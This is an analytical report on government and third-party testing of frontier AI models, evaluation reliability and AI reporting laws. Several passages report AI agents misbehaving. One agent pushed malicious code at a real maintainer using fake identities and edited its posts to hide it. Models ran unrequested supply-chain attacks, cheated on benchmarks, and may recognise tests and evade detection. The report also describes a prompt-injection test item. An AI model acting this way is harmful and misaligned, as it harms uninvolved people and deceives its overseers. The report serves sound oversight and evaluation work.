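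AISI still described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since better supporting software, a larger budget or human help could all improve the results. It is less convincing for the attack as a whole, because the error let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete. AISI plans to start future tests both from outside the network and from inside it, which should show how much the error mattered.

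Zero Energy also shows one difficulty with writing a particular test into a general standard. If lawmakers had required every developer to report whether its model could solve the range, the results would have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but not the successors from each other, because both solved it every time. The successors still differ in time and cost, so a lasting standard would have to require developers to report those too, and somebody would have to keep building harder ranges.

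### What CAISI has tested

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that month brought the number of participating developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements also cover testing after release, and staff from other parts of government can take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings.

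CAISI may be better placed than an ordinary laboratory in at least one respect, since some tests of weapons knowledge need secret information. But outsiders know little about its evaluations beyond their number, so they can't judge how good the evaluations are. When the government announced the agreements, it did not say which models the 40 or so evaluations had covered or what terms it had renegotiated, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials later told CAISI to take down the announcement, and that in June officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

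Some of the centre's work has still reached the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Answers to these questions could help somebody make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally right about half the time and that the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

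A government body helps to develop the test and a company runs it, which is fairly close to what Marc Warner proposed for the British institute. Scale keeps the questions private to prevent cheating. The scores measure whether a model's answers are correct, but not how much they add to what a novice could find in a textbook.

### When agents under test attacked real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from one of its testing systems. They found that AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

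AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that went beyond the task, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

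In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions did real harm, but it admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

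Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. The other five models never did in a total of 44 runs. The 21 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the out-of-bounds actions also came from one long effort by a single agent.

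AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the agents had not broken out of the test environment. Its report acknowledges that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI has not established how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

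Developers had similar trouble with their own tests that summer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in a test environment and took benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI's incident showed how important safety testing was. He had a point, since AISI saw something in Mythos 5 that it had not seen in any earlier model. But the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. With tighter controls, AISI could have learned much the same thing without involving them.

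AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It reported the incident to the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, according to Eastern Eye, and asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to carry out a review. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them, and was ready to resume most of its work. It later ran Zero Energy without internet access.

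A two-month pause was tolerable because no release depended on the tests. If developers had needed AISI's approval, the institute would have had to choose between delaying every new model and approving some without its most demanding tests. Any country that requires approval before release would need a second qualified tester or a rule for what happens when the first stops work.

Standard-setters have also responded to the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that on 16 October CAISI and two other American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include limiting agents to an approved list of network connections, testing the controls before use, and telling the public about incidents as early as feasible. AISI had learned from its own experience that the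 first was needed, which supports the view that people who write standards benefit from having run tests.

### An attack that nobody requested

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used simulations to measure how often the model exceeded its instructions, again with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they already trust.

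OpenAI, however, describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because ordinary programming seldom gives a model an opening for an attack, whereas AISI set GPT-6 Astra a hacking task without its usual filters. AISI's finding is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to let the model run security tests unsupervised, though OpenAI's figures offer some reassurance to a customer who wants help with a website.

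AISI's percentages also depend on both how often a model attempts a forbidden attack and how often it succeeds. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the security laboratory Irregular found the newer model solved 86 of 226 difficult cyber challenges, compared with 34 for the older one. Part of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may therefore reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to ignore limits. The danger to a victim is the same either way, but the remedy differs because a developer can train a model to follow its instructions more reliably, whereas customers often want the skill.

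### What developers and agencies did with the results

Testers and companies both say that government tests make models safer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said in the article, which The Indian Express reprinted. His account is plausible, and he is in a position to know, but he named no particular flaw. According to Jurnalul, Microsoft said that government evaluations would help it spot risks in its Copilot assistant, but this was only a prediction.

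The best documented fixes date from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led to engineering changes. OpenAI was describing its own conduct, but it had little reason to invent flaws in its product.

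These fixes are evidence that testing by agreement works, at least for faults that are easy to repair. The company had good reason to fix a flaw that could embarrass it, and it lost almost nothing by doing so. The fixes are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if test results gave it reason to cancel a product.

A government test that altered a release is harder to find. Anthropic cited its own fears when it announced that it was restricting access to Mythos Preview, six days before AISI published results confirming that the model was dangerous. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its filters in place, despite the behaviour AISI had seen in simulation without them. Anthropic built a system to block agents that try to escape a test, but CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* links it to the company's own incidents in July rather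 than to AISI's.

Public warnings have a clearer link to the tests. Help Net Security reports that after Zero Energy, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, and he expected open-weight models to be similarly capable during 2027. His advice included fixing known vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking offline any old internet-facing systems that nobody can monitor.

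Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Organisations that have ignored it for years may well continue to do so. Still, the NCSC could not have given such a specific reason for urgency without AISI's result, and it needed no power over OpenAI to issue the warning.

### Successes, failures and real attacks

A successful test proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. It adds that testers can make statistical predictions about similar tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how far an ability carries over to other settings.

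A failed test proves much less than a passed one. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

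Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. A model that succeeds on 26 per cent of attempts will fail all ten runs of a ten-run test about one time in 20, yet someone who made a hundred attempts with it would almost certainly succeed. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the success rate on that task, but they could not rule out that a better prompt or a different set of tools would raise it.

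Tests can justify a warning more easily than an approval. A government can warn companies about a new danger after seeing a model succeed once or twice, but an authority that approves releases needs to know that a model cannot do something, which no number of failed attempts can establish. The authority could still refuse a model that had shown a dangerous ability, but it should hesitate to call a model safe just because testers found none.

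Voluntary access also leaves some models without AISI results from before their release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

None of the ranges measures real-world harm. To use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did, a criminal would have to get past its safeguards, gain a foothold in a real network and avoid the people defending it. Haigh said that Zero Energy provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, so the danger is real. But investigators have to examine those attacks to find out which models the attackers used and how much the models helped.

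## Experiments on how far test results can be trusted

AISI stopped Claude Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens while the model was still improving, so its score depended partly on where the testers had set the limit. Every test involves many such choices. If two competent testers can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, a reporting standard or an approval rule can't rely heavily on their scores. Since 2024, institutes in several countries have tested models together to find out how much their results differ.

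### The first joint test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between strong models, but it wanted to learn about the testing rather than the model.

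One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4 per cent, or about one wrong answer in 28, while the Singaporean team measured 89.9 per cent, or about one wrong answer in ten.

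The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes unrelated to mathematics. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. The British score was 94.8 per cent.

Another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. For this benchmark, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

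| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's answer that is correct) with recall *R* (the share of the correct answer that the model gives) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

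The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, although each institute reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins cover chance variation within one institute's set-up but not the effect of choosing another set-up, so a reader who saw only one of the results would have been far too confident in it.

The network discussed registering methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results. It also found it useful to report the spread of scores across several prompting strategies instead of a single score. These remedies are sensible, but the institutes reconciled their mathematics scores only because they could read each other's code. A regulator comparing reports from rival companies would need the right to read the companies' code.

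The Americans also ran a test in fourteen languages and found that the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But they had given it worked examples of reasoning only in English, which may have caused part of the gap. Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on languages, which the network described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). According to Korea AISI, the exercise covered ten languages and two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The participants found that translations were imperfect, scoring was partly subjective and automatic scoring had limits.

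### Agents and their graders

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine governments and institutions took part, but not the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. The agents used simulated tools, which made the tasks less realistic but prevented harm to anyone outside the test. In one kind of task, an agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. It passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it obeyed, even partly. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two AI models graded the agents and human reviewers then graded them too.

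In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The human reviewers could consult the AI verdicts, which may have swayed some of them, so independent reviewers might have disagreed with the judges more often.

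How much an AI judge's errors change an agent's final score depends on their direction. Suppose human reviewers pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23. If the judge passes the agent on all 23, the score rises to 63. If the judge wrongly passes about as many tasks as it wrongly fails, the score stays close to 40, although nearly a quarter of the tasks are misgraded. A developer that reported only the total score would completely hide these offsetting errors.

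The two agents' highest pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent, compared with up to about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. UK AISI cautiously suggests that agents may be less safe than chatbots, but the scoring also lowered the pass rates. On some tasks, Seah and colleagues counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, so an agent could fail without doing anything dangerous.

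### Faults in the benchmarks

The UK led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Testers ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode, public benchmarks of hacking ability, and colleagues from other institutes then read the transcripts. The models had run into bugs in their virtual machines (the simulated computers they were working on) in between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI says the models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and that more capable models probably would have.

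Testers must decide how to score tasks with such faults. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, and 20 of the 50 it fails have bugs. Its score is 50 per cent if the testers count every failure, and 62.5 per cent if they leave out the 20 faulty tasks. If the model failed those 20 only because of the bugs, it would score 70 per cent on a repaired benchmark.

Even a flawless benchmark tests a model on only a sample of possible questions, so the score is uncertain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. With a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 per cent, so a rival that scored 87 might be no better. Testers would need about four times as many questions to halve that range.

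ISED suggests that testers hold back a large part of each benchmark to keep the questions out of models' training data. It describes safety institutes as well placed to look after the part held back.

NIST makes the more basic complaint that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. The institutes have begun to agree on better practice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of shared practices and open questions, and the network published a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026.

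### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. On SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, the American institute spent more time on its prompts than the British one and got a much higher score from the same model. When testing for a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is, so testers treat a result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

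The token limit a test needs varies from model to model. In the hacking tests of 2025, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to give up early, and the other kept going but achieved little with the extra tokens. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so a standard based on the 2025 result might have set the limit too low. UK AISI had warned that its finding might not hold for more capable models. It advised testers to find the point at which more tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it. That advice would suit a general standard better than any fixed limit.

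Full elicitation is expensive and isn't always necessary. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that developers can use easier tests or weak elicitation at first, as long as they do the full test well by the time a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level. It also proposes that developers show the software around the model is at least as good as an established public baseline. An outsider could check that without learning the company's methods.

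*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a different problem with reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their models often appear to perform well on tests of dangerous abilities, but the companies usually don't explain why they take these results as a sign of safety. A reporting standard that required only scores would not fix this.

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's successes are genuine. If the model has seen the questions before, or finds the answers in the test software, its score can overstate what it could do elsewhere.

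### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, and either would make the result less useful as evidence. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, said its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed and that its ways of measuring this were imperfect.

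METR (2026) raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive the behavioural tests were. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour they had missed and suspected there was more.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often engage in "metagaming", or roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. A model's awareness that it is being tested can therefore make it look worse than it is as well as better, so testers can't correct for it by lowering every score.

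OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate rates of bad behaviour. Suppose model A ignores 10 per cent of warnings in a test and model B ignores 20 per cent, while in real use they ignore 4 and 9 per cent. The test ranks them correctly, but a rule that used it to enforce a 5 per cent limit would reject A, which meets that limit in real use.

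Testers can make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added such measures to a tool that automatically checks models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI replays real conversations with identifying details removed. But OpenAI warns that a model may easily recognise a test as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. Good results may then become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

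### One model with three scores

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is also the clearest example of a score that depends on how the test is marked. METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks and works out a "50 per cent time horizon". A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model runs.

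GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that forbids the release of any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
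|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fails |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Fails |

The rows differ only in how the same model's answers were marked, and the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

There is a reasonable argument for each method. One reason to count an attempt as a failure is that a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But if the model could have done the work honestly, a failing mark understates its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids both giving undeserved credit and understating ability, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes makes some sense if the concern is a model that achieves its goal by any means, though the weakness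 it exploited in the test may have no equivalent in the real world.

Under such a law, the standard method would also give developers less reason to train their models not to cheat. Each time a model cheats on a task that it could have solved honestly, its estimated horizon falls, which makes it more likely to stay under the limit.

Choosing the standard method wouldn't settle the matter either, because the 24-hour limit falls within its interval of 5 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail if the law required testers to be confident that a model was below the limit. If testers instead had to be confident that it was above the limit before they could block it, the model would pass, even with the cheating attempts left out. Lawmakers would have to decide who bears the burden of proof, however much the marking improved.

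METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still believed, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That seems a fair use of incomplete evidence, but it depends on judgement and partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

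### Single questions and long conversations

A version of the marking problem also affects tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) described how such tests can mislead and acknowledged that the company's own claims rest on them. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

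In many tests, testers send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. But people often lead a model towards harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as a plan to help a widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question looks harmless on its own, and the user's aim becomes clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user over many turns, and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

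A model's safety score depends on the length of the conversations in the test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 2 per cent of the time, and each reply is independent of the others. It scores 98 per cent on a test with single questions, but its chance of getting through a conversation of ten replies without a harmful one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. It would probably do worse against a user who escalates. A rule that required a score of 95 per cent would have to state the length of the conversation, or developers could choose the test that suited them.

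Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect mark but gives no help to people who need it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. The company also warns that results can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

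Anthropic sells the models it tests, but these criticisms are more credible because they count against its own published scores. Its remedy has a drawback, however. Few people could read thousands of simulated conversations, so testers will often leave the grading to AI judges. Anthropic warns that such judges can miss harmful information and tend to favour longer answers, and the third joint exercise suggests how often they may be wrong.

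### Which uses can tolerate error

The tests still have uses. Researchers lose little when a test goes wrong, and in the first joint exercise the lessons came from the errors. A rough measure is also good enough for an early warning that leads only to more thorough testing. Developers can compare a new model with an old one fairly well if they test both in the same way, though a difference in how readily the two models recognise tests could still distort the comparison.

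Error matters much more with a pass mark, because a pass mark turns a range into a yes or no. A margin for error helps when the error is small and testers know its size, and supporters of approval before release could argue that other regulators already use such margins when they set pass marks on imperfect tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, a margin wide enough to cover METR's three estimates would have made the limit meaningless. Fixing every detail of the test in advance would make the scores more consistent, but ISED warns that overly rigid methods can encourage developers to game them.

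This kind of uncertainty is easier to handle with a reporting requirement, because nobody would have to pick one figure. The requirement could oblige a developer to publish all three horizons with their confidence intervals and explain how it treated cheating.

Developers already face this difficulty with their own thresholds. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that the company could not be confident of its decision given an estimate like that. Thezvi accepted Anthropic's judgement that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what result would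 have changed that judgement.

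## What reporting rules and general standards have produced

Thezvi could question Anthropic's decision only because the company had published its thresholds and explained how it applied them. Since 2023, several governments have tried to require this kind of disclosure for frontier models. The first American attempt was an executive order, which the next president revoked.

### The federal rule of 2023

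In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and the results of its red-team tests.

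The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs are slower. The government would therefore have known where somebody could train a covered model, as well as who had reported plans to train one.

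The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to defence. This let the administration act without a vote in Congress, but it also meant that a later president could end the scheme by revoking the order. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to require reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter on training planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

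The reports were confidential, so it is hard to say what the government learned from them. There may have been little to learn, since few if any models on the market had passed 10²⁶ operations by then. The order's most lasting result was the 10²⁶ threshold, which three states have since written into law.

### The rules in force or on the way

After California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, along the lines the experts recommended. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents SB 53 as a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill, which Anthropic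 supported, in September 2025.

New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they report | To whom, and how fast | Penalty |
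|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents, risks from internal use | The public; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
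| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, on the same thresholds | Safety framework, incidents | The public; incidents to a state office in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | The same thresholds | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; incidents and full audits to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, incidents in 72 hours or 24 | Civil action by the Attorney General |
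| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Technical documents, tests, risk assessments, serious incidents | The AI Office, "without undue delay" | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None lets an official hold back a model. Developers write their own frameworks, and in California a developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so developers there set much of the standard that the state enforces.

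The main American innovation is the Illinois audit. Each year, an outside auditor will check whether a large developer has followed its framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The developer will publish a redacted summary and give the state the full report. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. The state passed separate laws on auditors in 2026.

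The EU asks for more and gives companies a template. Its code of practice, drafted by experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework, then a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market. The code also replaces the Act's phrase "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights or property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

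For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $1 million in California, or 0.005 per cent of revenue, and $600 million in Europe. The Californian fine is too small to persuade such a developer to report an embarrassing fault instead of hiding it. Bad publicity might, and so might the state law's protection for whistleblowers, who can sue an employer that punishes them.

### California's first year

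Of the state laws, only SB 53 has a record to examine, and much of it is secret. The public can read developers' frameworks and their reports on new models, but incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymous summaries from 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government can count the incidents, let alone judge whether developers report all of them.

The office was also slow to prepare. When the law took effect, it offered contact details instead of an official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers. The guide advises companies to define for themselves some terms that the law leaves open, including "discover", although the 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. A company could reasonably decide that it discovers an incident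 when an engineer sees a strange log, or when its lawyers finish investigating a month later. The state could specify which in one sentence of guidance.

The first public dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework then called for safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. By requiring OpenAI to publish a framework, the law gave the group something to check the release against. But OpenAI had itself written the ambiguous wording it benefited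 from.

SB 53 also covers models that the public has never seen. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They note that the Californian and New York laws and the EU code all require plans for the risks of internal use. California also asks large developers for a summary of these risks every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. A model could therefore be used internally for six weeks and go on sale between two summaries. If the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, a report at the start of internal use would be more useful than one at the end of the quarter.

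Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect how other states and countries govern AI. That seems right, since New York and Illinois closely followed California's thresholds. But in doing so, they also adopted a compute threshold whose weaknesses Ball and Ramakrishnan had already described.

### Audits of what developers disclose

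Researchers were grading companies' disclosures before any of these laws took effect. The best-known exercise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models coordinates with partners. Companies get one point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much computation they used and how they monitor misuse. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

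The average had been 58 in May 2024. Part of the drop comes from the researchers' changes to the items and the list of companies. But Meta and Mistral, which were in both editions, fell from above 50 to 31 and 18, and the changed items are unlikely to account for all of that. The index measures openness, not safety. IBM came first although it makes none of the most capable models, and a company could score well while publishing nothing useful about biological weapons risks.

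Voluntary commitments give a clearer test, because companies choose them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. They had until the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the commitment worked for most of the leading companies. It had no visible effect on the other eight, and no authority could penalise them.

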